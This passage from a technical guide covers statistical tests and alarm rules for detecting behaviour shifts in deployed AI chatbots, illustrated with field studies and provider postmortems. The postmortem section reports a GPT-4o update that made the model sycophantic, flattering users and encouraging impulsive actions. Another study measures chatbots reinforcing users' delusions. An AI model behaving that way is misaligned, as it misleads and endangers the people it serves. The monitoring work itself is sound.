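The *Bonferroni correction* divides the level by the number of tests, so it flags a metric only if its p-value is at most 0.05/40, or 0.00125. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, however the metrics are related. *Holm's method* gives the same guarantee with more power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* controls the expected share of false alarms among the metrics it flags, which is a weaker guarantee. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05/40, and flags the k metrics with the smallest p-values. This keeps the expected share to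 at most 5% if the metrics are independent.

These corrections change how many simulations the operator needs. With 99 simulations, no p-value can be below 0.01, so neither Bonferroni nor Holm can flag a metric. Benjamini–Hochberg can flag metrics only if at least eight reach 0.01. A p-value of 0.00125 requires at least 799 simulations, which for 40 metrics means refitting both models to about 32,000 series.

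Most of that work is unnecessary, because a metric with a p-value near 0.5 after 99 simulations is very unlikely to end below 0.00125. *A Framework for Monte Carlo based Multiple Testing* (Gandy and Hahn, 2014) gives conditions under which a limited number of simulations leads to the same rejections as the exact p-values. Its method sorts the hypotheses into rejected, not rejected and still undecided, and bounds the chance of an error. *Optimal allocation of Monte Carlo simulations to multiple hypothesis tests* (2015) covers how to divide a fixed number of simulations among the tests to minimise the expected number of wrong decisions under Bonferroni. The operator should run most of the simulations on the borderline metrics.

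If the operator only wants to know whether anything has switched, one combined test is often better than 40 separate ones. Kübler and colleagues compare three combined tests of whether compressing a model has made it worse on any of several benchmarks. The first pools all the questions. The second ranks the largest standardised drop on any benchmark against simulations. The third, Fisher's method, adds up the logarithms of the p-values. Pooling had the most power when every benchmark got worse, and the largest-drop test had the most when only one did. For one compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, the p-values were 0.21 for pooling, 0.014 for the largest drop and 0.013 for Fisher's method, so an operator who only pooled the questions would have missed the decline. Flagging a model if any of the three tests rejects at 5% can raise the false-alarm rate, but to no more than 15%.

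Fisher's method assumes the metrics are independent, which is unrealistic when one faulty server can affect all of them on the same day. Shuffling whole days avoids this assumption, because keeping each day's 40 values together preserves the correlations between metrics. The analyst computes every metric's statistic in the real series and in each shuffled one, then ranks the most extreme statistic from the real series against the most extreme from each shuffled series.

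### Do two metrics share one regime sequence?

When a chatbot's refusals and accuracy each switch between two regimes, counting the combinations that occur, or *joint states*, can show whether they switch together. There are two joint states if refusals and accuracy always switch at the same time, and four if they switch independently. There may be three if refusals always change first and accuracy follows a week later. The null hypothesis is therefore two joint states, and the alternative is three or four.

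Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour measured the power of this test on simulated pairs of series. In each pair, both means switched between 2 and −2, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1 in one regime and 1.7 in the other, with a correlation of 0.75 between the two series. They then made one series switch earlier or later than the other, so that each extra joint state lasted 2% or 10% of the series. The table shows how often the LMC test rejected the hypothesis of two joint states.

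| Alternative | Length of each extra state | 100 obs. | 200 obs. | 500 obs. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three joint states | 2% of the series | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Three joint states | 10% of the series | 4% | 53% | 99% |
| Four joint states | 2% of the series | 29% | 41% | 91% |
| Four joint states | 10% of the series | 42% | 100% | 100% |

When the series did switch together, the test rejected between 1% and 6% of the time. With 100 observations, its power against three joint states was no higher. So if the test doesn't reject, an operator with 100 days of data can't conclude that refusals and accuracy changed at the same time. These figures are for wide gaps, between 2.3 and 4 standard deviations, and smaller gaps would need longer series.

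For two counts, the analyst has to simulate one shared sequence of regimes, draw both counts from it, and include any disturbance that affects both. Some metrics are also linked by definition. If the scoring rules count refusals as wrong answers, each additional refusal of a question the chatbot would have answered correctly lowers its accuracy. Refusals and accuracy would then switch together even if the chatbot's ability to answer questions never changed. Scoring accuracy only on the questions the chatbot answers removes this direct link, but accuracy can still change if the chatbot starts refusing mainly hard questions.

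## Telling regimes from a single break, drift, cycles and noise

Rejecting a single regime shows only that the one-regime model doesn't fit. The system may be switching between two fixed rates, but its rate may also be drifting, have changed once permanently, or follow the time of day. Distinguishing these possibilities takes further evidence, and a short series may not contain enough for any test to do so.

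### A drifting rate that looks like two regimes

The invented chatbot's daily refusal counts have a variance of 34.6, compared with 12.4 if the refusal rate were constant at 6.67%. Counts one day apart have a correlation of 0.55, and each further day of separation multiplies the correlation by 0.85. A refusal rate that drifts continuously can match all of these figures exactly.

Let θ_t be the refusal rate on day t, with mean θ̄ and variance V, and suppose that rates k days apart have correlation r^k. The formula for over-dispersed counts then gives the variance, and a similar one gives the covariance:

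Var(count) = n·θ̄(1 − θ̄) + n(n − 1)·V

Cov(counts k days apart) = n²·V·r^k

These formulas depend only on the mean, variance and correlation of the rate, so they are the same whether the rate takes two values or thousands. With two regimes, V is π(1 − π)d², or 0.000556, giving a standard deviation of 2.36 percentage points. The correlation r is p11 + p22 − 1, or 0.85. *Long Memory and Structural Change* (Diebold and Inoue, 1999) derives the same rate of decay for any two-regime chain.

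Now suppose that the rate has no regimes and moves a little every day:

θ_t = θ̄ + 0.85·(θ_(t−1) − θ̄) + η_t

where η_t is an independent random shock. The variance of this rate satisfies V = 0.85²·V + Var(η), so shocks with a standard deviation of 1.24 points give the same V as the two regimes. Rates k days apart have correlation 0.85^k, as before. The counts therefore have the same variance and the same correlations at every interval. With normal shocks the rate would fall below zero on about 0.2% of days, but a beta-distributed rate with the same mean, variance and correlations avoids that.

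A null model in which only the previous day's count carries over doesn't adequately allow for such drift. Under that model, a correlation of 0.55 after one day implies one of 0.55⁵, or 0.05, after five days. The switching and drifting series both have a correlation of 0.29 after five days, because the underlying rate persists while chance variation in the replies affects only a single day's count. A test using this null may therefore reject it because of drift alone.

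### What still separates them

A switching rate still differs from a drifting one in two ways. It takes only two values, and it stays the same on most days and then jumps, whereas a drifting rate passes through all the values in between.

| Constructed example, 200 prompts a day | Two regimes | Drifting rate (beta) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the daily count | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| Correlation one day apart | 0.55 | 0.55 |
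| Correlation five days apart | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Skewness of the count | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Excess kurtosis of the count (normal = 0) | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Standard deviation of the daily change in the rate | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |
| Days on which the rate jumps by 5 points | 1 in 15 | Almost none |

With 200 prompts a day, these differences are hard to see. The two-regime histogram has a flat stretch between about 16 and 20 refusals instead of a second peak. The kurtosis values differ by 0.8, but the sampling error of a kurtosis estimate from 200 days is at least 0.35. A switch changes the expected count by 10, but chance alone changes the count by about 5 from one day to the next.

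A larger battery of prompts makes regimes much easier to tell from drift. With 2,000 prompts a day, the regimes' counts centre on 100 and 200, and fewer than 0.2% of days have counts between 130 and 160, compared with about 23% under drift. A switch moves the expected count by 100, while chance changes are about 16, so a plot of the daily changes shows a few isolated jumps instead of a single bell curve. These figures assume that no disturbance affects a whole day's replies, which would blur the plots of both daily counts and daily changes.

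The analyst can also compare drift and regime switching with a Monte Carlo test. To model drift with the Hamilton filter, the analyst divides the range of rates into, say, 50 closely spaced values and allows moves mostly between neighbouring values. After fitting this model and the two-regime model to the real series, the analyst records the difference in log-likelihood. The analyst then simulates 99 series from the fitted drift model and refits both models to each, to see whether drift could plausibly produce a difference that large. Next, the analyst repeats the test with the two-regime model as the null. If the tests reject drift but not regimes, the evidence favours switching. If they reject neither, the series is too short or too noisy to distinguish the two.

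When the rate drifts, a Markov-switching model also tends to need more regimes as the series grows, because three or four levels approximate a smooth curve better than two. If each new month of data adds a regime whose rate lies between the existing ones, drift is the simpler explanation.

### Few switches in a long series

Standard tests for unstable parameters can't show which type of change occurred, because the best possible tests for different types all have the same power in long series with normal noise. Elliott and Müller (2004) showed this in *Optimally Testing General Breaking Processes in Linear Time Series Models* for many kinds of lasting change, from rare large breaks to small changes in every period. An analyst therefore loses no power by not knowing the type of change in advance.

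The result covers permanent changes. It does not cover regimes that recur many times, because the rate keeps returning to the same average. However, a series with only one or two switches does not yet show this return.

Economists found that regime switching can similarly be mistaken for *long memory*, in which correlations fade so slowly that events in the distant past still matter. Diebold and Inoue simulated 10,000 two-regime series of 500 observations and applied a standard 5% test of the hypothesis that there is no long memory. A two-regime chain has no long memory, but the test rejected the hypothesis in 46% of the series when both regimes had a 0.95 chance of continuing, and in 91% when the chance was 0.99. With 4,000 observations, the rejection rate fell to 17% for a chance of 0.95 but rose to almost 100% for 0.99. The confusion depends on how many switches the series contains. With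 a 0.99 chance of continuing, regimes last 100 observations on average, so a series of 500 contains only about five.

Conversely, Krämer and Sibbertsen (2002) show in *Testing for Structural Changes in the Presence of Long Memory* that long memory easily leads CUSUM tests, which add up a model's errors over time, to falsely detect a structural change at the usual thresholds. Shi's *Can we distinguish regime switching from long memory?* takes up the suggestion that analysts can tell the two apart once they control for the source of the confusion.

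Diebold and Inoue doubt that it makes sense to call one description true and the other spurious when both fit equally well. That is reasonable for forecasting. The choice matters more to an auditor, because a switch, unlike drift, has a date and perhaps a cause recorded in a deployment log.

Drift that follows a random walk is easier to recognise, because the average squared difference between two days' counts keeps growing with the time between them. For the invented chatbot, that average is 31 for counts one day apart, 60 for counts ten days apart and never more than 69. A random walk that starts with the same 31 would reach about 91 at ten days and 225 at thirty. This comparison can't separate regimes from a drift that returns to its mean, and it needs a series much longer than the regimes last.

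Regimes can also exist on top of a random walk, where they are hard to find. In Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour's simulations of random walks with 500 observations, the LMC test detected a two-standard-deviation switch in the mean 40% of the time.

### One lasting change

Quandt proposed testing for a change at an unknown date by computing the before-and-after test statistic at every possible date and taking the largest. The search leaves out dates near either end of the data, where one side would have too few observations. The econometrician Donald Andrews worked out how large that maximum tends to be when nothing has changed.

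Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks. Elliott and Müller point out that with 100 observations, there are more than 75 million possible combinations of five break dates, so the search needs an efficient algorithm.

These tests can also reject when the rate switches back and forth or drifts. Suppose an analyst compares the invented chatbot's first 100 days with its next 100 and treats the days as independent. Because the regimes persist, one half will often contain more days of regime 2 by chance, and the difference will be significant at the 5% level in nearly half of all series. A threshold that accounts for correlation between days prevents most of these false findings.

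*Misspecified Structural Change, Threshold, and Markov-switching models* (Carrasco, 2002) shows that tests designed to find threshold effects also have power against structural change and Markov switching. A significant result from such a test therefore doesn't show which of the three is present.

Levels that recur are better evidence of regimes. A model with five breaks gives six periods six separate rates, whereas a two-regime model allows only two. If the chatbot's rate goes from 5% to 10% and back several times, the estimated rates for periods at the same level should agree closely. The standard error is about 0.3 percentage points for twenty days in regime 1 and about 0.7 for ten days in regime 2. Three returns to 5% would be an odd coincidence if every break led to an unrelated level.

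Regime tests can also detect a lasting change, where the system never leaves regime 2 once it enters (p22 = 1). Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour simulated this case with a 90% chance of staying in regime 1 at each step and a mean that shifts by two standard deviations. The table shows how often each test rejected the hypothesis of a single regime.

| Regime 2 never ends | 100 obs. | 200 obs. | 500 obs. |
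|---|---|---|---|
| LMC, low carry-over (φ = 0.1) | 76.7% | 97.9% | 99.7% |
| MMC, low carry-over | 68.7% | 93.7% | 96.5% |
| LMC, high carry-over (φ = 0.9) | 7.2% | 8.1% | 9.9% |
| MMC, high carry-over | 5.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |

When carry-over is high, the tests hardly ever detect the change, because the single jump looks like a slowly fading shock. A change in the noise is much easier to detect. When the standard deviation doubled and the mean stayed the same, the LMC test detected the change in over 90% of series with 500 observations, whatever the carry-over.

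The high figures for low carry-over should be read with caution. Regime 1 lasts only ten observations on average in this design, so a longer series adds data almost entirely from regime 2. One series in ten should leave regime 1 after a single observation, and no test can reliably find one mildly unusual value among 500. Power should therefore level off at around 90% or lower. The simulated series may have spent longer in regime 1 than the stated probabilities imply. Either way, the results are weak evidence about how the test would perform when a provider replaces a model after months of stable behaviour, which would leave plenty of data from before and after the change.

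A clear break doesn't show that the change is permanent. If the new rate has lasted 90 days, the data are still compatible, at the 95% level, with a daily chance of up to 3.3% of returning to the old rate, so the new regime's expected duration could be as short as 30 days.

### Cycles in served models

A service that behaves differently in working hours would alternate between two levels without any random switching. This could happen if providers save computing power at busy times by sending requests to compressed versions of a model, which may give worse answers.

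Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for such cycles in a dated snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4o. From August to October 2025 they sent it the same physics question ten times every three hours, which gave 6,930 scored answers. Scores averaged 0.63 out of 1 and showed no upward or downward trend. They split the series into waves of different lengths and found six that exceeded a 5% threshold. They attribute 20% of the variance to these waves, whose combined swing is 0.14 from top to bottom. None had a period of 24 hours, but Tschisgale and Wulff interpret waves of 21 and 31 hours as a daily rhythm that changes over the week.

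Tschisgale and Wulff's own figures show that this evidence is weak. They applied the threshold separately to each of about 88 wavelengths, so about four should exceed it by chance. The scores of single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so an average of ten answers would have a variance of 0.26²/10, or 0.0068, even if the model never changed. The total variance implied by their results is about 0.0069, which allows for real variation of only one or two points on a 100-point scale. They acknowledge that they tested a single question and didn't establish server load as the cause. They suggest running the same test on a locally hosted model, which shouldn't show the cycle if load is responsible.

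Cycles of this kind are therefore plausible but not yet well documented, and an analyst should check for them. In a cycle, the correlation between rounds falls as the gap between them grows, often below zero, and rises again at 24 hours or seven days. With two persistent regimes, it shrinks steadily towards zero. Spell lengths also differ. If a regime lasts ten hours on average and ends at random, only about a fifth of its spells last between eight and twelve hours, whereas nearly all spells in a working-day cycle would.

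Measuring at the same hour every day removes a daily cycle but not a weekly one. The null model can allow for both by including a separate level for each hour and weekday. An analyst who shuffles the data should swap only rounds from the same hour and weekday, so that every shuffled series keeps both cycles.

### Noisy days, outliers and a changing mix of users

Shuffling whole days separates one-day disturbances from persistent regimes. If the test statistic is no larger for the real order of the days than for shuffled orders, the series may be over-dispersed, but it shows no persistence. Regimes that change at random every day would give the same result, and daily counts can't distinguish them from noise with the same distribution.

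A few extreme days can make a model selection criterion choose too many regimes. Pohle and colleagues explain that extra regimes can absorb any structure that a model leaves out, including outliers, seasonal patterns and differences between individuals. *Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models* (2024) reports how many regimes BIC chose for simulated series with three true regimes. It chose three in all 100 series where the chance of switching varied with the time of day, and four in all 100 series that contained outliers.

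To check whether a few extreme days account for the second regime, the analyst can remove the three most extreme days from the observed series and from every simulated series, then repeat the test. Treating all the series alike keeps the ranking of the observed result among the simulated ones fair. If the second regime disappears, the analyst should describe those days individually, because a one-day fault may matter a great deal but isn't a recurring pattern of behaviour.

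A changing mix of users affects only series that come from real traffic. Suppose a chatbot always refuses 2% of coding requests and 20% of medical ones. Its overall refusal rate is 5% when a sixth of the requests are medical and 10% when 44% are. If medical users are more active on some days than others, the overall rate switches even though the chatbot treats each kind of request the same way throughout.

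The remedy is to compute the refusal rate separately for each kind of request and combine the rates with fixed weights. In this example, the reweighted rate is constant. If a reweighted rate still switches, the mix of categories can't explain it, though the mix within a category still might, for example if medical questions become riskier. A fixed battery avoids the problem entirely, so the operator should run one alongside the live series. If only the live series switches, the cause is more likely the users than the system, unless the battery leaves out the kind of request where the system changed.

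### Checking the fitted regimes

If these comparisons support two regimes, the fitted model still has to describe the data well. Amengual, Fiorentini and Sentana (2025), in *The information matrix test for Markov switching autoregressive models*, note that researchers hardly ever check this. Their test examines each regime separately, weighting each day by its smoothed probability of belonging to that regime. It checks for skewness, unusual tails and changing variance within the regime, and for switching probabilities that vary when the model assumes they are constant. They recommend setting the rejection threshold with a parametric bootstrap, because the simplest version of the test is unreliable in short series.

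The test assumes normally distributed noise, so it suits average scores better than small refusal counts. For counts, a plot of the daily refusal rate within each regime, in date order, is useful. If the rate rises gradually within the supposed 5% regime, the switching model has probably split a drift into two levels.

### An order for the analyst

The cheapest explanations to check should come first, and the analyst should fix the order before looking at the series.

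1. **Check the measurement.** If stored replies get new scores or the frozen reference model moves, the analyst can report a change in the judge or the collecting process, and nothing yet about the system.
2. **Allow for users and the calendar.** If the variation disappears after reweighting the requests and giving each hour and weekday its own level, the analyst can report a change in usage or a cycle.
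3. **Test a constant rate with the right kind of noise.** If the test doesn't reject, the report should state the smallest gap between regimes that it would probably have found.
4. **Remove the extreme days, then shuffle the rest.** If the order of the days doesn't matter, the analyst can report unusual or noisy days but no persistent regimes.
5. **Fit one break.** If the rate looks constant on each side, the analyst can report one change around a certain date. Whether the old rate will return remains open.
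6. **Compare two regimes with drift, using each as the null in turn.** If the data reject only the regimes, the analyst can report drift. If they reject both, neither model is adequate. If they reject neither, the report should say that the rate varied persistently in an unknown pattern.
7. **Check the fit and count the visits.** If the data reject only drift, the two-regime model fits and the system has returned to each level several times, the analyst can report recurring regimes, with their rates and durations.

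The 5% error rate applies to each test separately, not to the whole sequence, and a short series may pass the early steps merely because the tests lack power. With 200 prompts a day for 60 days, an analyst studying the invented chatbot could probably conclude only that the rate varied persistently. Reaching the last step would take about 300 days, preferably with more prompts per day.

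## Detecting shifts in live AI systems

The tests described so far use a finished series to determine whether it had more than one regime. The operator of a live service instead needs to know whether the system has just changed. The operator has to judge this from a few new observations and will repeat the check daily or even hourly.

### The cost of checking every hour

If an operator tests a stable system every hour at the 1% level, the 720 tests in a 30-day month will produce about seven false alarms, and most teams would soon stop investigating them.

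Repeating a regime test as a series grows causes a similar problem. The ranking argument behind the Monte Carlo tests limits the false-alarm rate only for a single look at the data. With a 5% test of a normal average, the chance of at least one false rejection is 19% after ten equally spaced looks and 32% after fifty, and it approaches 100% as the looks continue.

Live monitoring therefore needs measures other than size and power. The *false-alarm rate* is usually stated as the average time until an alarm when nothing has changed. The *detection delay* is the average time from a real change to the alarm. Xie describes a general alarm rule, which computes a statistic from all the data so far and raises the alarm the first time the statistic exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay.

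### A cumulative-sum rule

The best-known alarm rule is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. For the invented chatbot, suppose that 5% is the normal refusal rate and the operator wants to know when it rises to 10%. Each day's count y out of 200 adds the natural logarithm of how much more likely that count is at 10% than at 5%:

y·log(0.10/0.05) + (200 − y)·log(0.90/0.95) = 0.747y − 10.81

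The operator keeps a running total W, which starts at zero and can't fall below it:

W = max(0, W + 0.747y − 10.81)

The total rises when the day's count is 15 or more and falls when it is 14 or fewer. On average, a day in regime 1 subtracts 3.34 and a day in regime 2 adds 4.13. The floor at zero lets the rule respond quickly to a switch into regime 2. Without the floor, a month in regime 1 would bring the total down to about −100, and regime 2 would have to last 24 days to bring it back to zero.

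If nothing changes, a threshold of b gives an average of at least e^b days until a false alarm, so a threshold of 5.9 guarantees an average of at least a year. For this chatbot the actual average is about six years, because the total usually jumps well past the threshold instead of just reaching it. When the chatbot enters regime 2 with W at zero, the probability of an alarm is 27% on the first day, 73% by the second and 91% by the third. The average delay is just over two days.

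The rule takes much longer to detect changes smaller than the one it was built for. At a refusal rate of 7%, W still falls on an average day, and an alarm takes roughly two weeks. At 6%, it takes months. A fall in refusals never triggers this rule, so the operator needs a second total to detect one.

These figures also assume binomial noise. If a disturbance affects all of a day's replies together, false alarms are more frequent. The operator should then set the threshold by simulation, as in the regime test.

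### An alarm on the filtered probability

An alternative is to run the Hamilton filter and raise the alarm when the filtered probability of regime 2 exceeds some level. The filter uses the same daily evidence, because applying Bayes' rule amounts to adding 0.747y − 10.81 to the log-odds of regime 2. The table continues the three-day example from the explanation of the filter.

| Constructed example | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 7 |
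|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals out of 200 | 16 | 18 | 9 | 11 | 19 | 17 | 18 |
| Cumulative sum W | 1.1 | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 7.9 |
| Filtered probability of regime 2 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

An alarm set at a probability of 0.90 sounds on day 2, which appears premature given the next count. The cumulative sum passes 5.9 only on day 7, and an alarm set at a probability of 0.96 would also sound that day. For this chatbot, the 0.96 alarm behaves much like the cumulative sum. After a run of ordinary days, it takes 23 refusals in a single day to trigger either rule, and their false alarms are about equally rare.

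The filter allows for regimes ending. Once the chatbot returns to regime 1, the probability of regime 2 drops within a day or two, whereas W may have climbed so high during a long spell in regime 2 that it takes many days to come down. Operators usually reset W after an alarm for this reason. However, the filter needs all four parameters, including the staying probabilities, which are hard to estimate from a series with few switches. It also assumes that the system has two regimes, so an alarm level of 0.96 doesn't mean that 4% of alarms are false.

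### Rules that survive constant checking

A cumulative sum will eventually raise a false alarm if the operator monitors for long enough. *Anytime-valid* rules limit the chance of ever raising one, however often the operator looks. Xie considers them well suited to language models, because people prompt these systems repeatedly and decide as they go when to stop.

The simplest such rule multiplies the daily likelihood ratios together from the first day and raises an alarm if the product reaches 20. The product starts at 1, and if the rate is still 5%, its expected value stays at 1, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20, so the rule has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

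The plain product has the same problem as a cumulative sum without a floor, because a month of normal days leaves it close to zero. The gambler can avoid this by dividing the stake among all possible dates of change, such as by reserving a share of 1/(k(k + 1)) for a change on day k. These shares add up to 1, so the guarantee still holds. If the rate rises on day 365, the share reserved for that day is small, so the logarithm of the likelihood ratio must reach about 14.8. At 4.13 a day, that takes 3.6 average days of evidence, compared with 1.4 for the cumulative sum.

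The better rule depends on what follows the alarm. Xie lists recalibration, human review and suspending a feature among the possible responses. If an alarm only triggers a larger round of tests, an occasional false one does little harm, and the cumulative sum is preferable because it is faster. The lifetime guarantee suits an auditor who intends to accuse a provider publicly of changing a model, but it depends on knowing the normal rate. If the true rate is 6% and the auditor has estimated 5%, the guarantee's 5% limit on false alarms no longer holds.

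### Following hundreds of services

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, the widest field study of deployed models, tracks the probabilities behind a model's output rather than behaviour such as refusals. Before choosing each *token* (a word or part of a word), a language model gives every candidate a probability, and some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The study's monitor sends the single letter "x" every hour, asks for one token in reply and records these log-probabilities. In laboratory trials on small open models, the method could often detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring costs about $0.14 a year per service at GPT-4.1 prices, whereas the two rival methods in the comparison would cost $146 and $332.

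The monitor followed 189 services from 10 providers for over four months. Every hour it compared the average log-probabilities of two neighbouring 24-hour windows. It reported a change only if the difference was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The researchers chose a strict rule because they had no independent record of real changes. The strictness makes sense, since an hourly test at the 1% level would have given about 3,750 false alarms over the combined observation time of 42.8 years, or about 375,000 hours.

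The rule found 37 suspected changes in 29 services, or 0.86 per service per year. The rate was 2.2 for Fireworks, while 19 OpenAI services had none in a combined 6.9 years. All but three of the suspected changes affected models with openly published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. No provider confirmed a change. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply to the researchers, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

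The 37 changes are good evidence that services change without notice, but weaker evidence that their behaviour changes. New hardware can shift the log-probabilities without affecting refusals. In one case the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the service splits text into tokens. The rule also tests for steps from one day to the next, so the averaging would blur switches that happened every few hours.

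Many services don't return log-probabilities. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely answer. At temperature zero, the answer to such a prompt alternates between the two tokens. Even a tiny change in the model's weights can break the tie, so that only one token appears, whereas an ordinary prompt gives nearly the same answer before and after a small change.

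Chauvin and colleagues found such prompts by trial and error and monitored 53 services for 23 days. They collected 50 reference answers to each of up to five prompts, then three new answers per prompt every day. They counted a change as lasting if the answers stayed close to the reference pattern for at least four days and then far from it for at least four more. Eight services met this condition. The changelog of one provider, Together AI, confirmed one of these eight changes. On 29 January 2026, the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different 14-billion-parameter model. Two more of the changes may be related to another replacement listed in the same changelog.

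Eight changes in 53 services over 23 days is about 2.4 per service per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second study covered cheaper services, a shorter period and a different definition of change. The four-day condition also excludes brief states, so these results don't measure how often services switch back and forth.

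Both methods work best as a first check that uses few resources. They can detect a change within a day or so, and the operator can then run the full battery of tests to find out whether refusals or accuracy changed too.

### Comparisons months apart

Studies that do measure behaviour usually compare two dates. In an early example, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to Kaplan's summary, they found large changes on several tasks. They also repeated questions to the same version and found that its answers differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. OpenAI had labelled these as different versions, so the study measured the size of a known replacement and didn't detect a hidden one.

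In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found that a chatbot's behaviour differed greatly between two dates, although the model's name had not changed. They tested how chatbots respond to users who show signs of mania or believe in conspiracies. Another language model played the user in 20-turn conversations, and graders counted harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as suggesting professional help. For 14 opening prompts, they compared their results from early October 2025 with those the SpiralBench project had collected in mid-August. The ChatGPT-5 model available to developers showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in August, but much more helpful than harmful behaviour in October.

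GPT-4o's results stayed about the same over those two months, so it serves as a rough reference, and a change in the grading or the simulated user is unlikely to be the cause. The most likely explanation is a new model under the old name, since OpenAI's documentation says this name points to whichever GPT-5 version ChatGPT currently uses. But two dates are too few to tell a lasting replacement from gradual drift, or from a temporary state on one of the dates. Daily tests would have shown which it was, and a small battery would have been enough to detect a change of this size.

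Kirgis and colleagues also found that testing a model through the developer interface isn't a reliable substitute for testing the product. GPT-4o showed 12.7 units of harmful behaviour per turn through the developer interface and 7.4 on the ChatGPT website, where the company can add its own instructions, filters and routing. A time series collected through one interface can therefore miss a shift in the other.

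### Shifts that providers have confirmed

Providers' accounts of shifts in their systems' behaviour give exact dates and causes, which outside monitoring can't. But they cover only the incidents a provider noticed and chose to publish, so they don't show how common such shifts are.

| Shift | Dates | Type | Could a daily series have shown it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users | 24–29 April 2025 | Temporary state | Yes, if it measured flattery |
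| Claude Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers | From 5 August 2025, main fix 4 September | Fault in 0.8% to 16% of requests | Probably not |
| Claude models produce stray characters and errors | 25 August – 2 September 2025 | Fault in some requests | Only with a check for stray characters |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 drops likely words | Late August – 4 September 2025 | Fault in some requests | Unclear, as it came and went |
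| Claude Code reasons less by default | 4 March – 7 April 2026 | Temporary state | Yes, with enough tasks run through Claude Code |
| Claude Code loses earlier reasoning | 26 March – 10 April 2026 | Fault in sessions left idle for an hour | Only if the battery included such sessions |
| Claude Code shortens its text | 16–20 April 2026 | Temporary state | Probably not |

#### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

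OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm, and on 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

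The full update was therefore in place for only two or three days before the first correction. Daily tests that scored sycophancy could have detected a large shift in that time, but only just. OpenAI's release tests didn't measure sycophancy, so there were no scores to which an alarm rule could have been applied. The standard evaluations and a trial with a small share of users looked good, and OpenAI released the model even though a few expert testers had said it felt slightly off.

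#### Faults in a share of requests

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains why Claude's answers worsened for some users in August and September 2025. From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among servers made the error more common, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Two more faults began on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes made the model overlook the most probable next word.

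A daily average score is a poor way to detect faults such as misrouted requests. Suppose a misrouted request has a 60% chance of a correct answer, compared with 80% normally. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average score falls by 0.16 points. Even in the worst hour, when 16% are misrouted, it falls by only 3.2 points, barely more than the 2.8-point standard deviation of a score on 200 fresh questions. Counting a rare symptom, such as foreign characters in an English answer, works much better because the normal rate is almost zero. Anthropic has since added a check of this kind.

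Once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too, so a user's experience could differ greatly from the average. An operator who sent a whole battery in one conversation might find nearly all the answers affected on one day and none on the next. The series would jump between two levels even though the fault affected a steady share of the service's traffic.

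Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the evaluations were noisy. The company states that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. If that is true, its models don't have the load-driven regimes that many users suspect, though the faults did depend on how the company distributed traffic.

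According to an Anthropic notice quoted by Willison (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 performed worse on some requests for 56.5 hours during one of these episodes, from the evening of 25 August to the early morning of 28 August (UTC). A battery sent every day at noon would have run twice in that time. The cumulative-sum rule needs about two days to detect even a large shift that affects every request, so its alarm could easily have come after the repair.

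#### Three overlapping changes in Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three problems in March and April 2026 that affected Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, and related products. The API, which developers use to reach the models directly, was unaffected, so measurements collected through it would have shown no shift.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered its assistant's default amount of reasoning to make answers faster, then reversed the change on 7 April after complaints. On 26 March it introduced an efficiency measure with a bug. Once a session had been idle for more than an hour, the assistant kept discarding its earlier reasoning until the session ended. On 16 April Anthropic told the assistant to keep its text short, then withdrew the instruction on 20 April after one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop.

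The overlaps would have made a daily series hard to interpret. In less than seven weeks, the product went through four abnormal conditions: less reasoning, less reasoning with the bug, the bug alone, and the length limit. It was normal for six days between the last two. A two-regime model would probably have divided the series into "good" and "bad" periods, and an analyst could have mistaken three unrelated decisions for one recurring state.

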